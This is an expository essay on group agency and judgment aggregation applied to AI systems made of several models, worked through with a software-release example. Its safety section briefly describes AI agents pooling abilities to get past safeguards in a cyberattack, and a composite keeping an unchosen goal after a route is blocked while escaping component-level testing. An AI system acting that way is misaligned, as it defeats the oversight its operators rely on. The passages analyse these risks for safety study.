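# Group agency, the discursive dilemma and AI systems built from several models

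## Group agents and composite AI systems: the basic ideas

Group agency is the capacity of an organised group, such as a company, a court or a state, to have beliefs and goals of its own and to act on them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out an influential theory of it in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group's beliefs and goals can differ from those of its members, but only if the group reaches its decisions in certain ways.

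Some AI systems now have a similar structure. Instead of one language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text), they use several models that divide a task, check one another's work and produce a joint result. Such a system is a composite, and each model in it is a component. Can a composite pursue a goal that none of its components has, and does the answer depend on how its builders connect the components? Answering either question requires a working idea of what it takes to have a goal.

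### What makes something an agent

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for an intentional agent, meaning one that acts on beliefs and goals:

- It has representational states, which encode how things are. These are its beliefs.
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. These are its desires or goals.
- It can interact with its environment on the basis of these states, and so pursue its goals in line with its beliefs.

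List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to the kitchen. The belief and the desire explain the action only when taken together.

Even a simple machine can meet the conditions for agency. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a robot whose only goal is to keep the cups, glasses and bottles on a table top upright. Its sensors scan the table, and when they register a bottle on its side, the robot rolls to the bottle, grips it and lifts it. In bad lighting, the robot may misjudge where the bottle is, and it may knock a bottle near the edge onto the floor. Pettit still counts it as an agent, provided that it perceives and acts reliably in normal circumstances.

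A sunflower also tracks a target, but few people would call it an agent. Pettit attributes the difference to what he calls purposive flexibility. The robot adjusts its behaviour to bottles of different shapes and sizes, at different distances and directions, whereas the sunflower responds only to the changing angle of the sun.

Firms can meet the same conditions. A firm's accounts and forecasts represent its costs and the demand for its goods, its targets set its goals, and through its staff it cuts prices or closes a plant when the figures change. Economists already apply standard models of rational choice to firms, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does. He also argues that firms really have attitudes, such as beliefs, judgments, preferences and goals, so that talk of what Microsoft intends is more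 than shorthand for what its managers intend. This claim is disputed. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) calls List's account of collectives as agents the most systematic recent one, but it also records the view that collectives have only "aggregated" agency and never "conglomerated" agency, which means roughly that a collective is a sum of individual agents and not a new agent.

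The three conditions do not require consciousness, feeling or moral understanding, so they are easy to meet. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that many AI systems seem to meet them immediately, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) already describes its systems in terms of states, actions and environments. Calling a composite system an agent is therefore a fairly modest claim. The contentious claim is that the goals it pursues are its own, rather than simply those of one or more components.

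### Combined effects, joint actions and group agents

A group can bring something about without being an agent. For example, pedestrians who each only want to get to work may jam a narrow street through their combined but separate actions. List mentions pedestrians on a street as a collection whose behavior we would explain no better by treating it as an agent.

Joint action is more than this. In Pettit's example, a child is in danger in the water, and nobody on the beach is able or willing to attempt the rescue alone. Everyone wants the child saved, everyone can see that the others want it too, and one plan stands out, which is to form a human chain. The bathers form the chain and pull the child out. They have intentionally acted together, but Pettit denies that they make up a group agent. Nothing about how the group is organised settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft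 on the beach, or if they had all been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff edge. One could only guess at the plan that helpful individuals would come up with. List similarly holds that when workers go on strike or villagers cooperate to provide a public good, the agency remains with the individuals.

A corporation is different because it has standing procedures for working out what to do in new circumstances, or in Pettit's phrase "a plan, as it were, for making plans". These procedures stay in force when staff come and go, so within limits there is a fact about how the corporation would revise its views and what it would do if a supplier failed or a rival cut its prices. This makes it a group agent, one agent that consists of many. Its members may disagree bitterly about its direction, but List does not count that against its agency so long as treating the whole as an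 agent remains indispensable for explaining what it does.

Pettit thinks that the human members of a group agent must at least knowingly go along with the part the organisation gives them, though they may have no acceptable alternative, like a worker who would otherwise starve. But he also accepts colonies of ants and bees as group agents, even though each insect follows a more or less mechanical programme. A language model that carries out the instructions in its prompt could resemble either the worker or the ant, but which one it resembles does not seem to matter for whether the whole system is an agent.

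### The intentional stance

The three conditions concern what is inside a system, which an observer often cannot see. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) starts from prediction instead. In the physical stance, an observer predicts what a thing will do by applying the laws of physics to its material make-up. In the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as its makers designed it, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and then which desires, and predicts that it will further those desires in the light of those beliefs. For example, the observer can predict that a chess computer will not take its opponent's knight because it knows that doing so would lead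 to the loss of its rook and it does not want that. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs in the fullest sense if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range. The abstract of *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds "whatever its innards".

Dennett's intentional stance is convenient for composite systems because nobody has to look for beliefs inside the components. But it applies too easily. Dennett himself finds that it works on thermostats and clams, and he repeats an electrician's advice that lightning "wants" to find the best way to ground. List therefore treats successful prediction as good evidence that something meets the three conditions, but not as what makes it an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) stay closer to Dennett in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They ascribe agency to a group when viewing its joint actions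 as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour, and have built a formal causal test on that basis.

### What a composite consists of

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons to use more than one model: agents can specialise, they can work in parallel, and they provide redundancy, since a second agent can verify a result or derive it again independently. It also claims that debate between agents can lead to solutions that none of them would have reached alone.

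*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) sorts combinations of models into centralised systems, in which one agent plans for all, decentralised systems, in which agents deal with each other as equals, and hybrids of the two. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) imagines a research group made of AI agents. One agent breaks a large goal into parts and hands them to a coder, a literature reviewer and a data analyst. The group's finished paper goes into a shared database, where a separate set of agents, which cannot see how the first group worked, reviews it or tries to replicate it. The same work warns that if all the agents sat in one hierarchy, a risk-averse manager agent might suppress a wild hypothesis before anyone could develop it. The two arrangements could use the same specialist models and differ only in their orchestration, which is the set of rules that determine which component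 does what, which components see which outputs, and how the outputs become a decision.

Suppose a software company uses a composite AI system to decide whether to release each proposed change to its product. Three models, A, B and C, examine every change and each give a yes or no on three statements: the change works, the change is secure, and the company should release the change. All three accept the company's rule to release a change if and only if it works and is secure.

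| Part | What it does | In the release system |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Produce judgments, plans or text | Models A, B and C each read the change and judge the three statements |
| Orchestrator | Hands out tasks and controls who sees what | A program sends the change to all three models and keeps their answers apart until the last one arrives |
| Shared memory | Keeps results for later use | A log holds past judgments, releases and faults |
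| Voting or judging step | Turns several outputs into one decision | The program counts votes, or a fourth model reads the three reports and rules on them |
| Tools | Act on the world | A script puts the change live or sends it back |

This system is easy to match to List's conditions. A log entry that the change is secure functions as a belief, the aim of releasing sound changes and holding back the others functions as a goal, and the script supplies the capacity to act. Whether the match is more than superficial depends on how the system is organised, and the rescue on the beach is a useful comparison. If A, B and C each released their own patches and the patches clashed, the broken product would be a combined effect. If the three models split up an urgent repair one night and never worked together again, that would be a joint action. The release system is a better candidate for group agency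 because it is a standing arrangement. Its orchestration largely determines what it would do with a change that worked but weakened the password check, or what it would do after the company had replaced model B with a newer one.

What the system believes is less obvious. If we say it believes whatever most of its components believe, we may attribute contradictory beliefs to it, because majority voting on each statement can leave a group with contradictory judgments even when every member is consistent.

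### Why agency of the whole matters for safety

List's paper is based on a parallel between group agents and AI systems. Both are goal-directed agents distinct from individual human beings, and both can make a real difference to the social world. He even suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. A composite AI system has features of both, since its components are electronic and their arrangement resembles that of a committee or a firm.

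The theory of group agency fits composite AI systems more closely, in one respect, than it fits the cases List mainly had in view. He notes that people are parts of a firm, but that they typically only design and operate an AI system, which makes them causes of it rather than parts. The components of a composite system are parts of it, as members are parts of a firm. A theory about how members' attitudes relate to those of the whole therefore applies more directly to a composite system than to a single model and its designers.

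Research on multi-agent systems is much older than language models. List observes that it has typically studied how agents interact, and paid less attention to whether the system as a whole becomes an agent. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), for example, defines a multi-agent system as a collection of autonomous agents that interact in a common environment, may cooperate or compete, and need ways to communicate and coordinate. Researchers can study all of this without considering whether the collection itself has goals.

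The omission has become harder to defend as composites grow. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from a group mostly at Google DeepMind, lists large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large human organisations. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that several simpler AI systems might inadvertently form an agent with capabilities and goals that none of them has individually. Two of the harms they mention do not require such an agent. AI agents that each act rationally can exhaust a shared resource through the combined effect of their actions, and agents can act jointly to carry out a cyberattack, pooling harmless abilities to get past safeguards. A group agent that works as Pettit describes could also keep pursuing a goal after one route is blocked or one component is replaced, because the procedures that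 chose the first route can choose another. Tests of each component on its own might not reveal that goal.

An actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, is a simple case of a whole pursuing something that its parts do not. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward an action will bring, and its objective is to make its prediction errors small. The other part, the actor, chooses the actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part has the reward itself as its objective, but Jørgensen and colleagues point out that together they still seem to pursue it. So a composite system can sometimes have a goal that none of its parts has, if one accepts a behavioural notion of goals. In this case the engineers want the system to seek reward and connect the parts for that purpose, whereas the worrying case is a system with a goal that nobody chose.

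Suppose that the orchestrator in the release system drops late reports, and that reports that find security flaws take longest to write. The composite will then lean towards releasing changes, although every component puts security first and no engineer decided to favour speed. This is a bias but not yet a goal, because extending the deadline would remove it. If the composite also found other ways to release changes quickly, such as sending the difficult ones to whichever model answers fastest, it would show the flexibility that separates Pettit's robot from the sunflower.

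## Why majority voting can leave a group inconsistent

The simplest way to work out what a group believes is to have its members vote on each question and record what most of them accept. Panels of judges do something similar, and legal scholars were among the first to notice that this method can leave a group with inconsistent views.

### From the doctrinal paradox to the discursive dilemma

In the 1980s and 1990s Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied how courts with several judges reach a verdict. In one of their cases, three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. By law the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The first judge finds that both conditions hold. The second finds a valid contract but no breach. The third finds no valid contract, but thinks the behaviour would have breached one. So two of the three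 judges accept that there was a contract and two accept that there was a breach, but only one holds the defendant liable.

The verdict depends on which questions the judges vote on. If they vote on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the contract and on the breach, and the court applies the law to the results, the defendant loses. Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces a similar example to Vacca, who published it in 1921.

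The paradox also arises when a legal rule joins its conditions with "or". Kornhauser and Sager describe an appeal in which the judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, one finds only that the confession was forced, and one finds neither. Two of the three judges want a retrial, but two also think the evidence was admissible, and two think the confession was voluntary.

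Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that the problem extends far beyond courts. In his example, the employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different one of these points, so every point gets two votes out of three, but nobody votes for the sacrifice.

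The questions do not have to come up at the same time either. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. Different members may have made up the majority each time, and if most members now oppose cutting other spending, the party cannot pay for its programme without borrowing. Pettit thinks that most groups run into the problem this way. Members who never agree on their reasons still build up a record of decisions, and eventually that record has implications for a new question. A composite AI system with a log of past judgments is in the same position, even if its components vote on only one statement at a time.

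Courts have to derive the verdict from the grounds, but other groups can also reason backwards. If the employees are sure they don't want the sacrifice, they can keep that vote, keep the votes on the danger and the loss of pay, and conclude that the protection is not effective enough. Pettit therefore sees a more general choice than the one courts face. A group can let every majority vote stand and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent by overruling the majority on at least one question when the votes conflict. He calls this the discursive dilemma because it is a hard choice and not, strictly speaking, a paradox.

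### The dilemma in the release system

Suppose that the software company from the previous section replaces its questions about whether a change works and is secure with two that are easier to check. Models A, B and C now judge three statements: p, the tests cover the change; q, the tests pass; and r, the company should release the change. All three models accept that r is true exactly when p and q are both true. These statements and their negations are the group's agenda, the set of propositions on which it must judge. For one particular change, the models return this profile, or list of all members' judgments:

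| | p: the tests cover the change | q: the tests pass | r: release the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model's verdicts follow the company's rule, but the majority verdicts break it. If the program logs all three majority verdicts, the script that acts on r will hold the change back, but a component that later applies the rule to the logged verdicts on p and q will classify the change as ready for release. List and Pettit doubt that a group could use judgments this irrational to guide its actions.

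Majority voting cannot produce a contradiction when statements conflict only in pairs. Any two majorities share at least one member, so if most members accept one statement and most accept another, somebody accepts both. Since that member is consistent, the two statements must be compatible. But three majorities may have no member common to all of them. In the table, A and B accept p, A and C accept q, and B and C reject r. In general, according to List, majority voting can produce a contradiction whenever the agenda contains three or more statements that are inconsistent together but consistent if any one is removed. In the release system, these statements are p, q and not-r.

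Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, turns this into a test of the rule itself. One rewrites the rule as a list of requirements, each of which demands that at least one of several statements or negations be true. Majority voting is safe if and only if the rule has an equivalent list in which no requirement contains more than two of them. The release rule amounts to these requirements:

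- not-r or p
- not-r or q
- not-p or not-q or r

However the rules are written, the company needs a requirement with three parts because it wants to release every change that the tests cover and that passes them. If it only wanted to stop untested or failing changes from going out, the two shorter requirements would be enough, and majority voting would be safe. The system could then accept p and q and still hold the change back without contradicting itself.

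### How often the contradiction arises

A consistent model can accept both p and q, only p, only q, or neither. Three models therefore have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles. The majority verdicts are inconsistent only if one model accepts both statements, one accepts only p and one accepts only q, and there are six ways to assign these views to A, B and C. If the models judge independently and each view is equally likely, the chance of a contradiction is 6/64, or about 9.4%. List (2002) gives the same figure for three voters in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*.

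Under these assumptions, adding voters makes a contradiction more likely. In List's calculations, the chance rises to 21.6% for 11 voters and approaches 25% as the group grows. In a very large group, the majority votes on p and q are like two separate coin tosses, so both statements win about a quarter of the time. But r almost always loses, because only about a quarter of the voters accept both p and q.

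However, small changes to the assumptions can make a large difference. Suppose each voter has a 26% chance of accepting both p and q, a 25% chance of accepting only p, a 25% chance of accepting only q, and a 24% chance of accepting neither. The chance of a contradiction then approaches 100% as the group grows. If the probabilities are instead 24%, 27%, 25% and 24%, it approaches zero. A large group's vote shares are close to the individual probabilities, and in the second case only 49% of voters can be expected to accept q, so the majority rejects q.

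The chance of a contradiction also depends on how accurate the voters are. Suppose that p and q are both true and that each of three models judges each statement correctly with the same probability, independently of everything else. At 60% accuracy the chance of a contradiction is 12.4%, and at 90% it is 3.9%. For large groups, the threshold is the square root of one half, or about 71%. Above it, more than half of the voters should get both statements right, and the chance of a contradiction approaches zero as the group grows. List shows that if accuracy is between 50% and 71%, a contradiction becomes almost certain, even though every voter does better than chance.

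The 9.4% figure is a baseline, not a forecast for any real system. *The semirandom likelihood of doctrinal paradoxes* notes that researchers have widely criticised the assumption of equal and independent chances as unrealistic. Language models may make the same mistakes, and three models that always agreed would never produce a contradiction. But orchestration could make contradictions much more common by giving the models specialised tasks. If all three models have the same probabilities of holding each view, the chance of a contradiction cannot exceed 22%. Suppose, however, that the company instructs B to look for failing tests and C to look for gaps in coverage. B may then often reject only q, and C may often reject only p, so the 22% limit no longer applies.

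### List and Pettit's theorem

A designer might hope to solve the problem by replacing majority voting with another method, such as a two-thirds threshold. List and Pettit prove that a whole class of methods fails. They define an aggregation rule as a function that takes a profile and returns the group's judgments. The group has at least two members, and its agenda contains two separate statements p and q, the combined statement "p and q", and their negations. In the release system, r takes the place of "p and q". List's later review sets out the requirements as four conditions:

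- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible profile in which each member's judgments are complete and consistent. Complete judgments take a side on every statement, and consistent judgments can all be true together.
- **Collective rationality:** for every such profile, the group's judgments are also complete and consistent.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which judgments. If A and B swap their judgments, the group's judgments stay the same.
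- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on each statement depends only on the members' judgments on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No aggregation rule satisfies all four conditions. The proof needs only one profile for an odd number of members and another for an even number.

Take an odd number n of members, with n at least 3. Members 1, 2 and 3 judge as A, B and C did. That leaves n − 3 members, which is an even number (possibly zero), so they can split into two equal halves:

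| | p | q | p and q | not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Half of the others | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The rest | no | no | no | yes |
| Number of supporters | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 | (n − 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

For example, p has the support of members 1 and 2 and of half of the others, which makes 2 + (n − 3)/2 = (n + 1)/2. The proof then runs as follows:

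1. By systematicity, the group's judgment on a statement can depend only on which members accept it, and the same set of supporters must have the same effect for every statement. By anonymity, only the number of supporters counts. Since p, q and "not both" have equally many supporters, the group must accept all three or reject all three.
2. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because p and q cannot both be true if "not both" is true.
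3. If the group rejects all three, completeness requires it to accept their opposites, which include not-p and "p and q". These also contradict each other.

When a group has an even number of members, a tie is enough to cause the problem. If half the members accept both p and q and the other half reject both, then "p and q" and "not both" each have the support of half the group. The group must therefore accept both statements, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. A tie-breaker in favour of "not both" would avoid this, but it would treat a statement differently from its negation and so violate systematicity.

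A different threshold does not help, because the proof relies on equal numbers of supporters and not on majorities. In a group of five where p, q and "not both" have three supporters each and "p and q" has two, none of the four passes under a two-thirds rule, so the group has no view on whether to release the change. Careless members are not the cause either, since everyone in these profiles is consistent. List and Pettit point out that also admitting inconsistent members would not help, because the rule would still have to deal with the consistent profiles.

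### Weaker conditions and dictatorship

List and Pettit regard universal domain as hard to dispute and anonymity as compelling, but they admit that systematicity is demanding. List splits systematicity into independence and neutrality. Independence requires the group's judgment on each statement to depend only on the members' judgments on that statement. Neutrality requires the group to use the same method for every statement. A company could reasonably reject neutrality, for example by requiring all models to agree that the tests cover a change but only a majority to agree that the tests pass. It could also reject anonymity and give more weight to its best model.

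Later researchers kept independence but replaced neutrality and anonymity with unanimity preservation, which requires the group to accept any statement that every member accepts. For many agendas, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always copies the judgments of one fixed member. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, prove one theorem that keeps systematicity and another that needs only independence. Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, and separately Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, worked out which agendas leave only dictatorships.

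The release agenda is enough to force a dictatorship if the rule has to be systematic. If the rule only has to be independent, the group can instead give every model a veto. It then accepts each of p, q and r if all the models accept it, and otherwise rejects it. In the profile above, the group would reject all three statements, which is consistent. The method works for every profile because all the models accept r exactly when they all accept both p and q. It also satisfies anonymity, but it is not systematic, because accepting p takes every model and rejecting it takes only one. In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2009) work out which agendas allow independent rules that treat members equally, and which allow rules that give no individual a veto.

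The veto method stops working if the company adds one more statement. Let s be "keep the change on file", which is true exactly when at least one of p and q is true. Suppose that, between p and q, A accepts only p, while B and C accept only q. All three accept s, so the group must accept it too, but the vetoes make the group reject both p and q, which is inconsistent. Every other independent rule that preserves unanimity also fails, unless it is a dictatorship.

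A set of models is decisive for a statement if the group accepts the statement when exactly those models accept it. Unanimity preservation makes the set of all models decisive. It also prevents the empty set from being decisive, because when no model accepts a statement, all of them reject it.

1. *The same sets are decisive for all four statements.* When every model accepts q, exactly the same models accept p and r. The group accepts q as well, so it must accept both p and r or neither. This means that p and r have the same decisive sets, and the same argument with p and q exchanged covers q. When every model rejects q, exactly the same models accept p and s, so these two also have the same decisive sets.
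2. *If two sets are decisive, so is their overlap.* Let one set accept p and the other accept q. The group accepts p and q, so it must accept r, and only the models in the overlap accept r.
3. *If a decisive set splits into two parts, at least one part is decisive.* Let one part accept p and the other accept q. All the models in the original set accept s, so the group accepts s, and it must therefore accept p or q.
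4. *One model is decisive alone.* Start with all the models, split them into two parts, keep a decisive part, and repeat until only one model is left.

We'll call this model D. A set without D can't be decisive, because its overlap with D would be empty. Any set that includes D must be decisive, because otherwise, by step 3, the models outside that set would form a decisive set without D. So the group accepts a statement exactly when D does.

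The general theorems depend on how closely the agenda's statements are logically connected. Most importantly, a chain of conditional entailments must lead from any statement to any other, including from a statement to its own negation. Each statement in the chain, combined with others on the agenda, entails the next. In the original release agenda, p and not-r together entail not-q, but no chain leads from a negated statement back to a positive one. Adding s makes such a chain possible, because not-p and s together entail q.

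Nehring and Puppe also assume that extra support for a statement never causes the group to drop it, and under that assumption such chains are enough to force a dictatorship. Without it, some strange non-dictatorial rules are possible on certain agendas. For example, three models might judge whether the old version of a program passes a test, whether the new version passes it, and whether the two versions have the same result. If the group accepts each statement exactly when an odd number of models accept it, the group will never contradict itself. But a statement with one supporter is accepted and one with two is rejected, so few people would want to use this rule. Dokow and Holzman do not need Nehring and Puppe's assumption, because their theorem excludes agendas with this structure.

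Even a very sparse agenda can be enough to force dictatorship. Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, build one from a single statement by repeatedly adding "necessarily" in front of it, and interpret the resulting statements in a model whose possible situations form a ring. They show that, for this agenda, any rule that preserves unanimity and treats statements and their negations symmetrically is a dictatorship. Rankings of three or more options are another agenda that can force dictatorship, and Dietrich and List derive Arrow's theorem about preferences from their own result.

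### Averages and medians of linked numbers

Components often produce numbers, such as estimates of costs or risks, instead of yes-or-no answers. A designer might combine these numbers by taking the average or the median (the middle value). Dietrich and List (2026) show in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that this can also lead to contradictions, and they mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one case where this happens. In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which must equal productivity per worker multiplied by the number of workers.

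| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the group's medians and averages are not. Multiplying the median estimates of productivity and employment gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. This happens because expert 3 gives the median estimates of productivity and employment, but expert 1 gives the median estimate of GDP. Multiplying the average estimates gives 3,090 billion, while the average estimate of GDP is about 3,016 billion, because the average of several products is generally not the product of the averages.

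Dietrich and List's new theorem applies whenever the constraints link three or more variables in a way that does not reduce to links between pairs. More precisely, there must be a combination of values for at least three variables that is impossible as a whole, although every part of it is possible. A productivity of 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion euros are such a combination. For problems of this kind, no aggregation rule satisfies all of the following conditions:

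- **Universality:** the rule accepts every profile of consistent estimates.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's estimates are consistent.
- **Anonymity:** the rule treats all members equally.
- **Pairwise neutrality:** when the group is divided between two complete sets of estimates, the rule favours neither. If the set that one camp supports wins, and the two camps then swap estimates, the same camp still wins.
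- **Issuewise independence:** the group's estimate of each variable depends only on the members' estimates of that variable.
- **Reinforcement monotonicity:** if a member changes their mind and adopts the group's estimates, the group's estimates stay the same.

Averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity as well as collective rationality. If half of the members estimate 10 and half estimate 20, the average is 15. If one member then moves from 10 to 15, the average goes up, even though that member has just adopted the group's view. Other familiar rules violate different conditions:

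| Rule | Conditions it violates |
|---|---|
| Median of each variable | Collective rationality |
| Average of each variable | Collective rationality, reinforcement monotonicity |
| Lowest estimate of each variable | Collective rationality, pairwise neutrality |
| Most common complete set of estimates | Issuewise independence |
| One fixed member's estimates | Anonymity |

Dietrich and List consider issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity the easiest conditions to question. It is not obvious why a group's estimate of GDP should ignore what its members think about productivity and employment. But a rule that violates either condition will sometimes let members move the result in their favour by misreporting their estimates.

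A larger group may be more likely to reach consistent judgments, but only in favourable circumstances. Suppose the members judge independently and are equally reliable, and that for each variable, each member has a better than even chance of not overestimating it and a better than even chance of not underestimating it. As such a group grows, its median estimates become more likely to match the true values, which are consistent with one another. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, partly because members often rely on the same evidence.

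### Consistency at a price

These theorems show that no rule satisfying the conditions can guarantee consistent judgments for every profile, though many profiles still produce them. Majority voting, for example, gives the three models consistent verdicts in 58 of the 64 possible cases. A group can guarantee consistency in every case if it gives up one of the other conditions. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, stresses that aggregation is still possible despite the impossibility results. In her view, the difficulty is that there are too many ways to aggregate judgments, and they can lead to different decisions.

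The company could give up systematicity by having the models in the release system vote only on p and q, then deriving r from the results. The system's judgments would always be consistent, but given the profile in the table, it would release a change that two of its three models would have voted to hold back.

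## Decision procedures that keep a group consistent

In the premise-based procedure, a group votes on its reasons and derives its decision from the results. Other procedures can also keep a group consistent, but each gives up at least one of the theorem's four conditions: universal domain, collective rationality, anonymity and systematicity. The table shows the procedures' results when three models judge p (the tests cover the change), q (the tests pass) and r (release the change). Model A accepts all three, model B accepts only p, and model C accepts only q.

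| Procedure | How it works | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Vote on p and q, then derive r | yes | yes | yes |
| Conclusion-based | Vote on r only | no view | no view | no |
| Sequential priority, order p, q, r | Vote on one statement at a time, unless earlier results settle it | yes | yes | yes |
| Sequential priority, order r, p, q | The same, in a different order | yes | no | no |
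| Distance-based | Choose the consistent set of judgments with the fewest disagreements | tie | tie | tie |
| Quota above two thirds | Accept a statement or its negation only if more than two thirds of the models do | no view | no view | no view |
| Fixed decider (here B) | Copy one model | yes | no | no |
| Specialists | C decides p, B decides q, then derive r | no | no | no |
| Deliberation | Discuss first, then vote on everything | depends on who changes their mind | | |
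| Feedback | Vote, look for conflicts, then revise a judgment | depends on what the models revise | | |

### Giving up systematicity

The premise-based procedure gives up both parts of systematicity, neutrality and independence. It isn't neutral because it treats r differently from p and q, and it isn't independent because it bases the group's judgment on r on the votes on p and q, ignoring the models' own judgments on r. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit conclude that a group has to drop both parts to find a compelling way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The vetoes in the previous section dropped only neutrality, and adding one statement to the agenda made them fail.

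The procedure works if every combination of answers to the premises is possible and each combination settles everything else on the agenda. The premises p and q meet this condition, but p and r do not, because a group that rejects both p and r still has no view on q. Some groups receive their premises from outside. List and Pettit mention promotions committees, which have to judge whether a candidate is formally qualified, has enough experience and would work well with colleagues. A political party that votes on taxes, defence and other spending is not given premises in this way. Someone has to decide which of these questions is the conclusion, and the procedure may then overrule the majority on that question.

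Whether overruling two of the three models on release is bad depends on which mistakes the company most wants to avoid. Any model that accepts r also accepts p and q, so the premise-based procedure releases every change a direct vote on r would release, and some others. Suppose each model judges each premise correctly 60% of the time, and all these judgments are independent. If the tests cover a change and pass, the premise-based procedure releases it 42% of the time, compared with 30% for a direct vote. But if the tests cover the change and fail, the premise-based procedure wrongly releases it about 23% of the time, compared with 15% for a direct vote.

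The case for voting on the premises is clearer in larger groups. If the models are better than chance on both premises, a very large group will almost always get both votes right and so reach the right decision. In such a group, a direct vote on r would block almost every sound change if the models' accuracy were below the 71% threshold from the previous section.

Under sequential priority, the group takes the statements in some order and votes on each one, unless its earlier judgments already settle the answer. Nobody has to divide the agenda into premises and conclusions. In the order p, q, r, the group accepts p and q by two votes to one and must then accept r. In the order r, p, q, it rejects r and accepts p, again by two votes to one, and must then reject q. In the order r, q, p, it must reject p. The group overrides the majority on whichever statement comes last, so whoever sets the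 order can choose the result.

Often nobody chooses the order deliberately. The party that votes on taxes in January and defence in June is following a sequence if it treats those votes as binding in September. A different calendar could have produced a different programme from the same members. The ranked agenda rule in Slavkovik's lecture notes instead starts with the statements that have the strongest support. The order then depends on the members rather than the calendar, but the rule can't set an order for the release profile, because all three majorities are two to one.

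The distance-based rule considers the whole agenda at once. It compares each consistent set of judgments with each model's judgments, counts the statements on which they differ, and picks the set with the lowest total:

| Consistent set | Disagreements with A | Disagreements with B | Disagreements with C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept p, q and r | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Accept only p | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
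| Accept only q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Accept none | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The sets with a total of 4 are the models' own judgments, so the rule gives a three-way tie. A tie-breaker that favours holding changes back would settle the decision on r, but the system would still have to choose between B's reason (the tests fail) and C's (the tests don't cover the change).

The result also depends on the distance measure. If a disagreement about r counts double, the totals become 6, 5, 5 and 6, and the system holds the change back. If it counts half, they become 3, 3.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and the system releases it. The measure also matters when the group is judging a single quantity. Dietrich and List note that minimising the sum of the plain differences gives the median, while minimising the sum of their squares gives the average. Choosing the distance measure therefore gives a person some of the power that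 setting the order gives under sequential priority, although this power is harder to see.

Another drawback is the amount of computation required. Two independent premises allow four consistent sets of judgments, while twenty allow more than a million. Slavkovik says judgment aggregation generally takes a lot of computation, though she thinks better methods could make it more practical.

### Giving up collective rationality

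Collective rationality requires consistency and completeness, and a group could give up either. Some liberals have argued that inconsistency in a democratic body isn't always bad. List and Pettit are unconvinced, especially when the group is supposed to act as an agent. Giving up completeness is more promising, because a group can't contradict itself on questions it doesn't answer.

The conclusion-based procedure has the models vote only on r. A majority, two of them, vote against it, so the system holds the change back. But the procedure produces no group judgment on the reasons for that decision. If another component has to fix the change, the log doesn't show whether it needs more tests or a code repair. List and Pettit point out that groups often have to justify their decisions to their own members or to outsiders, and a group that votes only on conclusions has no collective reasons to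 give them.

A high quota also avoids contradictions by leaving questions open. In the release system, a contradiction takes at most three statements, such as p, q and not-r. If more than two thirds of the models accept each of these, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one model must accept all three. Every model is consistent, so the group can't accept all three. Other agendas may need a higher quota. For example, if four statements conflict only when all four are accepted, the quota has to be above three quarters.

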